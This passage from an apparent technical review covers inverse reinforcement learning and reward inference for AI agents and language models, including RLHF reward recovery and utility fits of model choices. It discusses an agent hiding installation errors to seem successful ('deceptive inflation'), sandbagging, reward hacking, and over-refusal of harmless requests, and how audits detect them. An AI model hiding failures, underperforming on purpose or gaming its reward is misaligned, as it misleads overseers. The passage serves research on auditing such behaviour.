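Suresh and Doshi first tested marginal MAP on such a grid, where a drone watched a fugitive. The forest hid the fugitive's movements 10% to 40% of the time, and near the goal the drone's camera could report the wrong cell 30% of the time. They measured how much value the learned policy lost under the fugitive's true reward. Marginal MAP lost much less than a version of EM that they had extended to handle noise, and its losses grew more slowly as the forest hid more of the path.

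In the second test, a robot arm learned to sort onions using 12 recordings of a person doing the task. The recordings had an average of four blocked steps each, and about 30% of what the camera recognised was wrong. The arm then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy.

| | Marginal MAP | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions put in the bin | 23 | 16 |
| Good onions put in the bin | 2 | 10 |
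| Good onions left on the table | 18 | 15 |
| Blemished onions left on the table | 7 | 9 |
| Correct, of 50 | 41 | 31 |

Marginal MAP also learned more than ten times as fast as EM in this test. The 95% interval for its accuracy advantage is about 3 to 37 percentage points. The gain is hard to attribute to the summing itself, because the two methods also used different behavioural models and only marginal MAP used a prior. EM also searches for a reward that makes the visible entries likely, so part of its disadvantage may come from stopping at poor local optima.

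### How much information could be missing?

In the cases so far, the analyst knew which entries were missing. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers an analyst who suspects that the decision-maker saw something the log omits, but doesn't know what. In its example, doctors give one treatment to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and another to everyone else, but the records omit blood pressure. To the analyst, either a quarter of the decisions were mistakes or the doctors knew something the data leave out.

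Benac and colleagues assume the second, on the grounds that the doctors are experts. They then look for the smallest change to each episode that would make its actions look optimal:

$$\min_{\{z_n\},\,\theta}\ \sum_n\lVert z_n\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{n,t}\big\lVert a_{nt}-\pi^*_{r_\theta}(z_n,x_{nt})\big\rVert\le\zeta.$$

Here $x_{nt}$ is what the log recorded at step $t$ of episode $n$, and $a_{nt}$ is the action. The vector $z_n$ stands for everything missing from the log of that episode, $\pi^*_{r_\theta}$ is the optimal policy for the fitted reward, and $\zeta$ is the mismatch the analyst will tolerate. If every $z_n$ is zero, this is ordinary IRL. The method minimises the size of $z_n$ because an unrestricted $z_n$ could encode the whole sequence of actions and explain everything.

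Size means nothing if the model can shrink $z_n$ and multiply its effect to compensate. Benac and colleagues prevent this by fixing how it enters the reward:

$$r(z_n,x,a)=\bar r_\theta(x,a)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{-\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\,z_{n,k,a}.$$

The first term is a reward shared by all episodes. Each other term raises or lowers the reward for one action near one point $\mu_k$ in the space of recorded observations. The size of $z_n$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and each entry counts once even if it affects many steps.

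The program fits the model in two phases:

1. It sets every $z_n$ to zero and fits the shared reward by maximum-causal-entropy IRL, to explain as much as possible from the recorded data.
2. It freezes the shared reward and fits the $z_n$ to what remains, with a penalty on their size. A further penalty keeps the policy for $z_n=0$ close to that of the first phase, so any improvement has to come from the perturbations.

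For the log without test results, the first phase gives the preference of 1.10 for retrying. To make every recorded action 95% probable at a temperature of 1, the second phase has to shift the log-odds by 4.04 in each of the 25 runs that ended in a submission and by 1.85 in each of the other 75 runs, an average of 2.4. If the log had included the test results, the shared reward could have explained every action, and the perturbations would have been close to zero.

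The average shift can be smaller than 2.4. A shared preference of 2.94 for retrying would already make each of the 75 retries 95% probable. Only the 25 submissions would then need shifts, of 5.89 each, and the average would fall to 1.5. Freezing the reward after the first phase shows what the recorded data can explain, but it may overstate the minimum shift in the original problem.

### Results on navigation, cancer and intensive care

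Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, and hospital records. Each accuracy below is the share of actions that the fitted policy matched. For navigation, it counts only actions in places where the hidden information matters.

| Data | Ordinary IRL | With perturbations | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
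| Navigation, two linked decisions | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent decisions | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, one feature hidden | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, two features hidden | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer, only the month visible | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
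| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation tasks are the best check because the amount of hidden information is known. An agent walks to a central area and turns left or right according to a signal that the log omits. The average size barely changes when a second turn depends on the same signal, but more than doubles when it depends on a second, independent signal. In the cancer simulator, where 500 simulated patients each had up to 30 monthly decisions, the size rose as the researchers hid more features.

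The intensive-care data cover 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure. Adding weak predictors to the time of each decision hardly changed the size, but adding all the recorded features cut it by more than half. The measure therefore responds to information that affects decisions, not to the number of features. The size was still 5.63 with every feature included, perhaps partly because the doctors also used bedside observations that were never recorded.

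The accuracies with perturbations are weaker evidence, because the program fits each $z_n$ to the actions of the same episode. In the intensive-care test, the program had 120 adjustable numbers for each stay, which averaged about 60 decisions, although the penalty pushed many of those numbers towards zero. For a new patient, $z_n$ would be unknown.

### Possible gaps and actual gaps

A large perturbation can help the analyst decide where to look for a missing field, but it does not restore the field. In the test log, it would show that something separates the 25 submissions from the 75 retries, but that could be a test result, a message from a user or a time limit. In the cancer simulator with only the month visible, the largest perturbations fell near months 3, 9 and 22, where ordinary IRL made most of its mistakes. A similar cluster just after each test run would be a reason to check whether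 the logger had stored the results.

The measure can also miss gaps. If the agent saw a warning in every run and always responded the same way, the shared reward would account for the effect, and the perturbations would be small.

This result depends on the assumption that the agent acted nearly optimally. An agent that ignored its tests and submitted at random a quarter of the time could produce the same log, and the method would give the same value of 2.4 for possible missing information even if nothing relevant was missing. Real mistakes, changing goals or sandbagging in some runs would have the same effect. Doctors' training gives the assumption some support, but for an AI agent the analyst would need separate evidence, such as its success on assigned goals.

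Benac and colleagues warn that their localised perturbations may be hard to fit when observations have many dimensions. Their hospital data had 15 variables, whereas a language-model agent responds to pages of text.

### When the evaluator sees only part of an episode

The person whose preferences an analyst wants to infer may also lack information. People who compare two episodes of an AI system's work may see only a summary or a terminal log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what can be inferred from such comparisons.

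In their model, the evaluator sees an observation sequence $o$ and forms a belief $B(s\mid o)$ about which sequence of states $s$ produced it. If $G(s)$ is the return the evaluator assigns to a sequence, the episode seems to be worth

$$(BG)(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s),$$

and the evaluator chooses between two episodes as in the Bradley–Terry model, with these values as the scores. A factor $\beta$ multiplies the scores and sets how consistently the evaluator chooses the better-looking episode.

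Suppose the analyst knows $B$ and $\beta$ and has unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues prove that another return function $\tilde G$ fits them all exactly when

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The first condition, $G'\in\ker B$, means that the change $G'$ averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. The second, $G'\in\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, means that some reward function on states can produce the change when its rewards are added up over time. If only $G'=0$ meets both conditions, the comparisons determine the return up to a constant.

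One of their examples has an agent installing CUDA, software for running programs on graphics cards. The agent can add an instruction to the command that discards any error messages. A successful installation produces the same log either way. With invented numbers, the two return functions below fit every comparison equally well:

| What happened | What the log shows | Evaluator's belief given that log | $G$ | $\tilde G$ |
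|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed, errors not hidden | Success message | 80% | 5 | 3 |
| Installed, errors hidden | Success message | 20% | 4 | 12 |
| Failed, errors not hidden | Error message | 100% | −1 | −1 |
| Failed, errors hidden | Nothing | 10% | −3 | −3 |
| Not attempted | Nothing | 90% | 0 | 0 |

A success message has the same value under $G$ (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8) and $\tilde G$ (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.8). But if half of all installations succeed, the best policy under $G$ is to leave errors visible, with an average return of 2 compared with 0.5 for hiding them. Under $\tilde G$, the best policy is to hide them, with an average return of 4.5 compared with 1 for leaving them visible. The ambiguity between $G$ and $\tilde G$ can therefore reverse which policy is best, whereas potential shaping, the main source of ambiguity with complete data, never changes the best policy in the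 original environment.

Results are worse still if the developers assume that the evaluator saw everything. A blank log then looks worth 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, which is better than the −1 for an error message, so training would favour hiding errors even though the evaluator's real preference is $G$. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite failure, overjustification, occurs when an agent gives up too much of what the evaluator wants in order to show that it did well, for example by printing a long log that the evaluator would rather not read.

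Lang and colleagues compared the two assumptions in four small simulations, two with CUDA and two with NumPy. Learning that used the correct beliefs found the best policy in three of the four, while learning that ignored the evaluator's limited view never found it. The theorem shows that the comparisons determine the return in both NumPy simulations. The comparisons do not determine it in the CUDA simulations, and the researchers attribute the one success there to luck.

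To use the theorem, an analyst has to know what evaluators believe when they see each log. Small errors in those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return if no ambiguity remains, but people rarely form beliefs about every detail of a long episode. It may be easier to change what evaluators see. In the CUDA example, a log that included the agent's command would make all five outcomes look different from one another, and the comparisons would then determine each outcome's return up to a shared constant.

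## Has reward inference recovered the training goals of language models?

Language models are a good test of reward inference because developers train many of them on a reward that exists as a program. Researchers can choose a reward, train a model on it, infer a reward from the model's replies and compare the two. The inferred rewards have agreed fairly well with the originals, but only for single replies and for goals the researchers knew in advance.

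### Reward from a ratio of probabilities

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and trains it to earn more reward without changing too much. For a prompt $x$ and possible replies $y$, the training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;b\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the trained model behaves exactly like the reference model and grows as they differ. The number $b$ sets the price of each unit of divergence. Now define the policy

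$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/b}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=b\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+b\ln Z(x).$$

Substituting this for $r$ turns the training objective into $b\ln Z(x)$ minus $b$ times the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. Only the divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) credits this solution to Rafailov and colleagues (2023). The solution is the noisy choice rule with temperature $b$, except that the agent gets a bonus for staying close to the reference model instead of for acting randomly.

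Suppose $b=0.1$ and training raises the probability of a reply from 0.02 to 0.08. The reward for that reply is then $0.1\times\ln 4\approx 0.14$ higher than for a reply whose probability did not change.

The term $b\ln Z(x)$ stays unknown, but it is the same for every reply to a prompt. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *IR³* that comparing the two models' replies determines the reward up to such a constant. Longer tasks have the same free number for each state, and here each prompt is a state. Here the constant never changes which reply is best, because a reply does not affect which prompt comes next. But it does prevent us from comparing rewards between prompts, so we can't tell, for example, whether refusing a dangerous request earned more reward than solving a sum.

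The formula also measures only the difference between the reference model and the trained model. If both flatter users in 60% of their replies, the ratio does not show that either model favours flattery.

### What an ordinary log lacks

To apply the formula, an analyst needs four things that behaviour logs rarely contain:

- *The probabilities.* A log usually holds one reply per prompt, and a long reply hardly ever recurs, so the analyst cannot estimate its probability by counting.
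- *The reference model.* *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) builds a reward of this kind from models whose base and instruction-tuned versions are both public. But RLHF often starts from a model that has already had other fine-tuning. Comparing the final model with the base model would then mix the effects of both stages.
- *The value of $b$.* Without it, the analyst knows the reward differences only up to scale, as with an unknown temperature.
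- *Evidence that training reached the optimum.* If training had stopped when the probability was 0.04, the formula would give 0.07 for the same true reward. Nothing in the formula reveals the error, because it gives an answer for any two models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, uses it to define an implicit reward for any policy.

### Comparing samples instead of probabilities

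Samples from both models can replace the probabilities. A classifier is shown two replies to the same prompt, one from each model, and learns to guess which came from the trained model. If training made the first reply four times as probable and left the second unchanged, the odds are 4 to 1 that the first came from the trained model. The classifier therefore learns log-odds of $\ln 4=1.39$, which is the reward difference of 0.14 divided by $b$.

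Beigi and colleagues trained a network on this task, using one reply from the trained model and four from the reference model for each prompt. They tested it on Llama-2-7B with five public reward models as the true reward. The rank correlation between inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 means they put replies in the same order. Both rewards scored the same reply higher in 84% to 88% of pairs. The abstract reports only the highest correlation, 0.89. In one test, the correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 sets of replies to 0.89 with 50,000, and did not improve with 100,000.

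Comparing an inferred reward with the true reward is a stricter test than measuring its accuracy at the task the reward was for. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They then fitted a linear reward to the base model's internal representation of each text using maximum-margin IRL, which looks for a reward that scores the trained model's replies well above the original model's. Their version penalised a pair more heavily when the original model's reply scored higher.

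The paper's main text reports that the inferred rewards classified texts as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger. An appendix gives weaker results on 500 test sentences, half of them toxic. The smaller model's reward correctly classified only 50% of the toxic sentences and 99.2% of the others, which makes its accuracy 74.6%. The larger model's reward correctly classified 95.2% of the toxic sentences and 74.0% of the others, which makes its accuracy 84.6%.

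The larger model's inferred reward agreed with the true reward, which was about 83% accurate, on only 72% of the sentences. Two classifiers with the same accuracies as these rewards, but unrelated mistakes, would agree on roughly 73%. The inferred reward could detect toxicity, but these figures provide no evidence that it reproduced the true reward's particular mistakes, which an auditor would most want to find.

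Some individual cases show the same gap. One test sentence was an instruction to stop editing a page, followed by an insult. Removing the insult raised the true reward from 1.28 to 4.13, but the smaller model's inferred reward rose only from 1.37 to 1.39.

The method also works only if training has changed the model. When Joselowitz and colleagues applied it to models whose RLHF had barely reduced toxicity, the reward inferred from the smaller model classified every test sentence as non-toxic.

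### Several rewards with similar accuracy

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the smaller model's inferred reward after each of 60 passes of fitting. Eight of the 60 versions classified toxicity well, with F1 scores above 0.80, but the rewards they assigned differed. Some gave large penalties for toxic text, while others gave large bonuses for clean text. Adding a constant to every score would be harmless, but the versions also differed in the gap between their scores for toxic and clean text. The size of that gap matters in retraining, where the reward is weighed against a penalty for divergence.

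The researchers consider this variety useful because a developer can choose the version that suits a task. It is a drawback for an audit, because the versions came from one fitting process on one model and their differences are therefore not evidence of different goals or different people's preferences.

### A posterior over the training reward

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead estimate a distribution over rewards in *The Alignment Auditor*. They trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters to avoid toxicity, again with a classifier as the true reward, and added a test on Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they collected a continuation of about 20 tokens from the trained model and another from the original. They model the reward as $\theta^\top\phi(y)$, where the features $\phi(y)$ are fixed and consist of the model's internal states averaged over the text. A Bradley–Terry model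 gives the probability that the trained model's text is better.

The prior on each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero. The exact posterior is hard to compute, so the paper approximates it with a separate normal distribution for each weight, ignoring correlations between weights. It splits the pairs into five equal rounds and uses the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

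A repeat of the exercise used helpfulness as the goal and a public reward model as the true reward. The table gives results for two sizes of Llama model. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. For single texts, the ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen good text scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one.

| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
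|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ordered correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Ranking score, single texts | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Calibration error, pairs | 4.3 points | 4.6 points | 3.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Calibration error, single texts | 9.4 points | 5.2 points | 5.6 points | 7.1 points |

A larger model clearly helped with single texts on toxicity. On helpfulness it made almost no difference to accuracy, and calibration became slightly worse.

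The pair accuracy for toxicity may partly measure something other than toxicity. On a set of high-risk prompts, the original models wrote toxic text only 12% to 26% of the time. If the texts differed only in whether they were toxic, a judge could recognise at most 26% of the pairs and would have to guess on the rest, for an accuracy of about 63%. The accuracy above that must come from finer gradations in the classifier's score or from other differences between the two models, such as style. A reward inferred by predicting which model wrote a text also includes any side effects of training.

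The calibration figures for pairs also need checking. Bou and colleagues report a Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, of 0.053 for the 1B model on toxicity. Each pair the model gets wrong has a squared gap of at least 0.25, so an accuracy of 75.2% implies a score of at least 0.062. The two figures therefore can't come from the same predictions on the same pairs.

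A posterior is meant partly to show where the inferred reward is unreliable. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the reward separated the altered cases from the rest with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. The toxicity classifier alone scored at most 0.58. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. Most of that correlation is built into the reward model, because the variance of a linear reward is a weighted sum of squared features and the features were centred on the training data. Unusual text therefore gets a high variance whatever the pairs show. The variance is useful for detecting unfamiliar text, but it is weak evidence of whether the language model's goal is ambiguous there.

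### Does a shrinking posterior mean a better-identified reward?

Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the log determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which under their approximation is the sum of the weights' log variances. This measure fell in each of the five rounds, which they take as direct evidence that the reward was becoming better identified. For the 1B model on toxicity, it was −196 after a single-round fit and −897 after the five-round procedure.

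Splitting the data into rounds cannot itself provide information. With two batches of data, Bayes' theorem gives

$$p(\theta\mid D_1,D_2)\propto p(D_2\mid\theta)\,p(D_1\mid\theta)\,p(\theta),$$

whether the analyst uses the batches in turn or together. If the single-round fit used all the data, the gap between −196 and −897 must come from the approximation or from incomplete fitting, since every round adds another 3,000 optimisation steps. If it used less data, the comparison measures the effect of more data. In either case the gap is less dramatic than it looks. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers. With one weight for each, the change means that a typical weight's standard deviation fell by about 16%. The proportion of pairs ordered correctly went from 76.0% to 75.2%, although the ranking score for single texts improved from 0.80 to 0.83.

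A more serious problem is that this posterior has to shrink, whatever the data contain. Write $v_j$ for the variance of weight $j$, $\Delta\phi_{ij}$ for the difference in feature $j$ between the two texts of pair $i$, and $p_i$ for the modelled probability that the trained model's text is the better one. At the best fit,

$$\frac{1}{v_j^{\text{new}}}=\frac{1}{v_j^{\text{old}}}+\alpha^2\sum_i\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]\,\Delta\phi_{ij}^2,$$

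where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale and the expectation is over the new posterior. The added term is never negative, so the variance never rises. Bou and colleagues treat an expanding posterior as a warning of conflicting data or a wrong model, but a fully converged fit would never give that warning. If someone assigned the labels "trained" and "original" at random, the probabilities would stay near one half, where $p(1-p)$ is largest, and the posterior would shrink at least as readily.

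A posterior can also narrow around a wrong answer. Suppose training rewarded only short replies, the features include politeness but not length, and the trained model's reply is the more polite one in 80% of pairs. With a nearly flat prior, the estimated reward for politeness is 1.39, although the true reward is zero. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.25 after 100 pairs to 0.025 after 10,000.

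Ignoring correlations makes this worse. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, so the pairs can determine only the sum of their weights. Each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, and the data measure the sum with a standard error of 0.1. In the exact posterior, each weight still has a standard deviation of 0.71, and no amount of data takes it below that. The approximation used in the audit gives 0.10, which keeps shrinking as data are added. The ambiguity would appear to be almost gone even though the data cannot separate the two weights.

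Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, rely on a similar argument. Their method adds stricter constraints for pairs that the inferred reward orders wrongly or scores almost equally, and they prove that this leaves fewer candidate rewards. The remaining candidates are not necessarily closer to the truth, because if the trained model's reply was by chance the more toxic of the two, requiring it to score higher excludes the true reward.

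### Retraining on the inferred reward

A better test is to train the original model again with the inferred reward and compare the result with the model trained on the true reward. This tests the inferred reward on text that neither model had written before.

When Bou and colleagues retrained Llama-3.2-1B on the average reward from the first round, it learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And" instead of sentences. The fragments avoided toxic words but were useless as continuations. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Neither the original nor the trained model normally wrote such fragments, so the first fifth of the pairs contained little evidence about how to score them. Models retrained on the rewards from rounds two to five wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

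In Joselowitz and colleagues' experiments, training the smaller model with the true reward reduced the proportion of toxic outputs on one test from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training it with the inferred reward reduced it to 6.2%. The larger model provides little evidence because the original training, with the true reward, only reduced toxicity from 23.7% to 22.2%. Training with the inferred reward reduced it to 22.3%.

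Beigi and colleagues' retrained model averaged 4.41 on the true reward, compared with 4.55 for the model they were trying to reproduce and 2.15 for the reference model, so it recovered about 94% of the gain. Across the five reward models, GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's replies in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The models' output distributions matched less closely. Retraining roughly halved the divergence from the target, from 0.046 for the reference model to 0.024.

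Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the same pairs without fitting a separate reward, did slightly better, with an average of 4.52 and a divergence of 0.018. A method can therefore reproduce the behaviour without producing a reward that anyone can inspect. Retraining from the same starting point on similar prompts may also fail to reveal that a reward credits the wrong feature. In the politeness example, a model retrained to be polite would write shorter replies if politeness and brevity went together.

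### Finding shortcuts in the inferred reward

Beigi and colleagues fit a separate reward so that they can break it into parts. The last layer of their reward network is linear, so if that layer's input is a sum of features, the reward is a sum of the features' contributions. They obtain the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

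The next step needs about 100 to 500 replies that earned a high reward in an unwanted way. For each feature, the researchers compare its average contribution on these replies with its average on ordinary ones. They flag features whose contribution is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level. They then add up the flagged features' contributions to give each new reply a hacking score.

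They tested the score on three kinds of reward hacking: an artificial case in which a flawed reward stood in for a better one, long-windedness, and refusing harmless requests. The chance that a hacked reply scored higher than an ordinary one was 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 respectively. Using the flawed training reward as the score gave 0.68 to 0.72. A simple rule designed for each case gave 0.79 for long-windedness but at most 0.63 for the other two.

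The method flagged 22 features for long-windedness, and GPT-4o's descriptions of them fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. When further training penalised the flagged features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2% and refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%, which is evidence that the features affect behaviour.

The method can only look for kinds of hacking that someone has already recognised and labelled, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor who suspects a model has learned an unknown shortcut would have no examples to start from.

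### From single replies to agent logs

All of these tests treat a whole reply as one action with an immediate reward. An agent takes many actions, and, as in the search-and-submit example, the probability of each one also reflects what may follow. Without discounting, the formula for a single step becomes

$$b\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-V(s).$$

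*Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar decomposition for text generated one token at a time. Within a single reply, each token leads to a known next state, so the intermediate values cancel, as in potential shaping, and an analyst can still recover the total reward up to a constant. In an agent's run, tool results are uncertain, so the values no longer cancel exactly. A lucky or unlucky result moves the agent to a state worth more or less than expected.

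Work on longer sequences has so far had narrower aims. *rePIRL* (2026) infers a reward for each token of a reasoning task without access to the expert policy or its reward, but it aims only for a reward from the same family as the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) includes a test on a language model that makes short series of arithmetic tool calls, where each step has a correct tool. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) reduces the trajectories of language-model agents to a small number of states and actions, then learns a reward from rankings of whole trajectories, which a language-model judge can supply. This reward helps to improve the agent, but it reflects the judge's preferences rather than the goals the agent was pursuing.

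Knowing the goal in advance also made the tests easier. The researchers studying toxicity chose prompts likely to produce toxic text, so toxicity was an obvious difference between the models, and they knew to check the inferred reward for it. An auditor examining a coding agent would have to guess which tasks matter. If the logs contained no task with a faulty test, even a perfect estimate of the log-ratio might not show whether the developer had rewarded code that works or code that passes the tests.

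## Do a language model's choices fit a single utility function?

An auditor who can question a model can describe two outcomes, ask the model to choose one, and repeat this for many pairs, rather than wait for a log that happens to contain a revealing task. If the choices fit a single utility function, which gives each outcome one number, the auditor has a compact summary of what the model favours. That summary may not predict what the model does outside the questionnaire.

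### The Thurstonian model

A standard statistical model for such choices goes back to Thurstone in 1927. Each time an option comes up, its utility takes a random value from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the option with the higher value wins. The difference between two independent normal values is also normal, so

$$P(i\text{ chosen over }j)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

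where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. If both variances are 1, choosing A over B 76% of the time implies a difference in means of 1.0, because $\Phi(1/\sqrt2)=0.76$. As in the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between options matter. The Thurstonian model also lets some options have noisier utilities than others.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted this model to language models' choices between pairs of outcomes, some of them morally or politically loaded. They reported that a single utility function fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Developers probably did not intend some of the fitted utilities, such as those that placed a higher value on people of some nationalities than on others.

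*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the exercise with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes concerned religions, animal species, countries and government policies. In a typical outcome, 1,000 people from a named country are saved from terminal illness. Utilities fitted to choices between some pairs of outcomes predicted the choices on other pairs with an average accuracy of 94.4%, and the least accurate of the 28 fits scored 88.9%.

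### Strong stochastic transitivity

High accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends only on which option is chosen more often in each pair. Suppose a language model chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. A utility function that ranks A first and C last predicts the more common choice in every pair. But utilities that match the first two percentages greatly overestimate the third. The Thurstonian model with unit variances predicts 95% for A over C, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts 94%.

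Strong stochastic transitivity is a condition on these strengths. If $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half, it requires

$$p_{AC}\ge\max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC}).$$

In the example, A would have to beat C at least 80% of the time. Any model that gives each option a fixed score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score satisfies the condition.

A Thurstonian model with unequal variances can violate strong stochastic transitivity. If A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, the probability of choosing A over B is 69%, B over C 92%, and A over C 83%. This is a violation because 83% is below 92%. However, unequal variances can never push the third probability below the smaller of the first two, so they cannot explain the 60%.

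*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the condition on seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair of items from lists of 50, answering one of four questions: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, or which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings.

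The researchers measured how far $p_{AC}$ fell short of the required level, averaged over all sets of three items. Sampling noise produces some shortfall even when a single ordering is correct, so they needed a null model for comparison:

1. They scored each item by its average win rate against all the others.
2. They fitted an increasing curve from the difference between two items' scores to the probability of choosing one over the other. The curve could have any increasing shape.
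3. They simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve and calculated the shortfall in each.

The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly all cases. This held within each combination of wording and presentation order, so neither wording nor order explains the violations. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 35B on cities) to 9.2 points (OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas). A single ordering therefore approximates the choices very well in some cases and poorly in others.

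The null model assumes that all options are equally noisy, so unequal variances could explain some of the excess violations. But some of the violations are full cycles, which unequal variances cannot produce. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

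### Several orderings in one model

Inconsistent choices can come from a mixture of consistent orderings, much as a group of consistent voters can produce a cycle. Suppose a model follows the ordering A > B > C 60% of the time, B > C > A 20% of the time, and C > A > B 20% of the time. It then chooses A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80%, and A over C 60%, as in the example.

Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five orderings:

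$$p_{ij}=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right].$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of choices that follow ordering $k$, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in that ordering, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the model picks at random. To guard against overfitting, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on those pairs. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

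This supports the mixture as a description, but the mixture does not explain all the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit gave a single ordering even though the choices violated the condition. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the unexplained excess was 7.7 points. The fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the car dilemmas used the equivalent of 4.9 orderings, close to the limit of five. In simulations, the method recovered up to four known orderings well but was less reliable with five. Chawla and colleagues also say that they cannot distinguish several orderings from noise correlated across items.

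A model's choices can fit several orderings without reflecting several sets of values. On the city task, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the ordering with the most weight. Denver is the 19th largest US city, so this is confusion about a fact. The car dilemmas are closer to a test of values, but the "preferences" they record are forced answers, and half the prompts also gave the model a role to play.

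### Default choices between investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured models' attitudes to risk when nobody had told them how much risk to take. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

For the seven open-weight models, the researchers could measure the strength of a preference directly. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. At a temperature of 1, the difference between the logits for "A" and "B" is the log-odds of choosing A over B, so one run per question gives the exact probability. For the five proprietary models, the researchers mostly had to estimate the probability from repeated answers.

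The choices passed several tests of economic rationality. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. When two choices implied a ranking of three portfolios, the third choice agreed with that ranking 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, with Claude 4.5 Haiku the lowest. This test measures only the direction of each preference, so a model with the 80%, 80% and 60% pattern would pass it.

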